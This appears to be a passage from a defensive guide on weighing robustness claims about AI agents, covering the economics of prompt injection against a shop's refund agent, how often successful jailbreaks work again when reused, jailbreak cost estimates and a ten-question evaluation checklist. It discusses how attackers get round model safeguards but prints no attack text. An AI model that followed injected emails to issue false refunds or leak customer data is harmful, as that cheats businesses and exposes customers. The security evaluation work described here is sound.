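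A low attack success rate gives more protection if defenders limit retries. If the shop suspends an account after 20 suspicious emails, an attacker with a success rate of 0.05% per email has about a 1% chance of succeeding with each account and needs roughly 70 accounts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. The limit helps only if the shop notices the failed attempts and the attacker can't practise elsewhere on a similar agent.

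### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

A defence can be worth having even if a persistent attacker will eventually beat it. Schneier on Security takes this view of prompt injection, which it says can't be prevented in general but can increasingly be blocked in specific cases. Nasr and colleagues think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Suppose each attempt to get a false $20 refund costs a thief 2 cents. At a success rate of 3.77%, the thief needs about 27 attempts on average, so each refund costs about 53 cents. At 0.05%, the thief needs 2,000 attempts and spends $40, twice what the refund is worth. This solves most of the shop's problem, even though the agent is still vulnerable.

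That holds only if the thief has to start again each time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had beaten, at least half worked again. If the thief's $40 attack works half the time when reused, the next refund costs only 4 cents. The high cost of the first success therefore protects the shop for long only if the shop notices the attack and repairs the agent before the thief can reuse the attack.

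Whether a defence deters attackers also depends on how much a successful attack is worth to them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak that reliably gets help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs for four models differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That would deter someone merely curious, but probably not a well-funded group planning an attack. Whoever pays can also share the jailbreak with others.

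Any such price is also temporary, because models as capable as Gemini 4 Argon will become cheaper. Within 150 queries, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios when attacking itself, while weaker models succeeded against it in about 3% at most. The shop should repeat its tests when attackers gain access to better models, even if its own agent hasn't changed.

### A checklist for judging a claim of robustness

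Someone choosing a model or a defence usually has only the developer's claim to go on. These questions help to judge it:

1. **What does the percentage count?** A low rate per attempt can hide a high rate per scenario, and "within 15 attempts" is a harder test than one attempt.
2. **Did the attackers go last?** If the attacks are older than the defence, the result is only a minimum estimate of the risk.
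3. **What did the attackers know?** A result that depends on keeping the design secret may not survive its publication.
4. **Could the same attackers beat an undefended system?** If they couldn't, their failure against the defended one means little.
5. **Were successes still increasing when the budget ran out?** If the claim gives no budget, nobody can tell.
6. **Did people take part, and did anyone check the scores by hand?** Without both, some successful attacks are probably missing from the count.
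7. **Did the test cover the product on sale?** A figure for the model alone leaves out the filters, permissions and tools around it, which can make the product safer or less safe.
8. **Who ran the test, and has anyone else repeated it?** Developers choose which results to publish, and two honest tests can rank the same models in opposite orders.
9. **How many harmless tasks does the system still complete?** The figure should come from the same version and settings as the security result.
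10. **What would one success cost?** If the answer is a $20 refund, a small remaining risk may be acceptable. If it is a customer's address, the buyer should ask what stops the agent from revealing it after an attack has worked.
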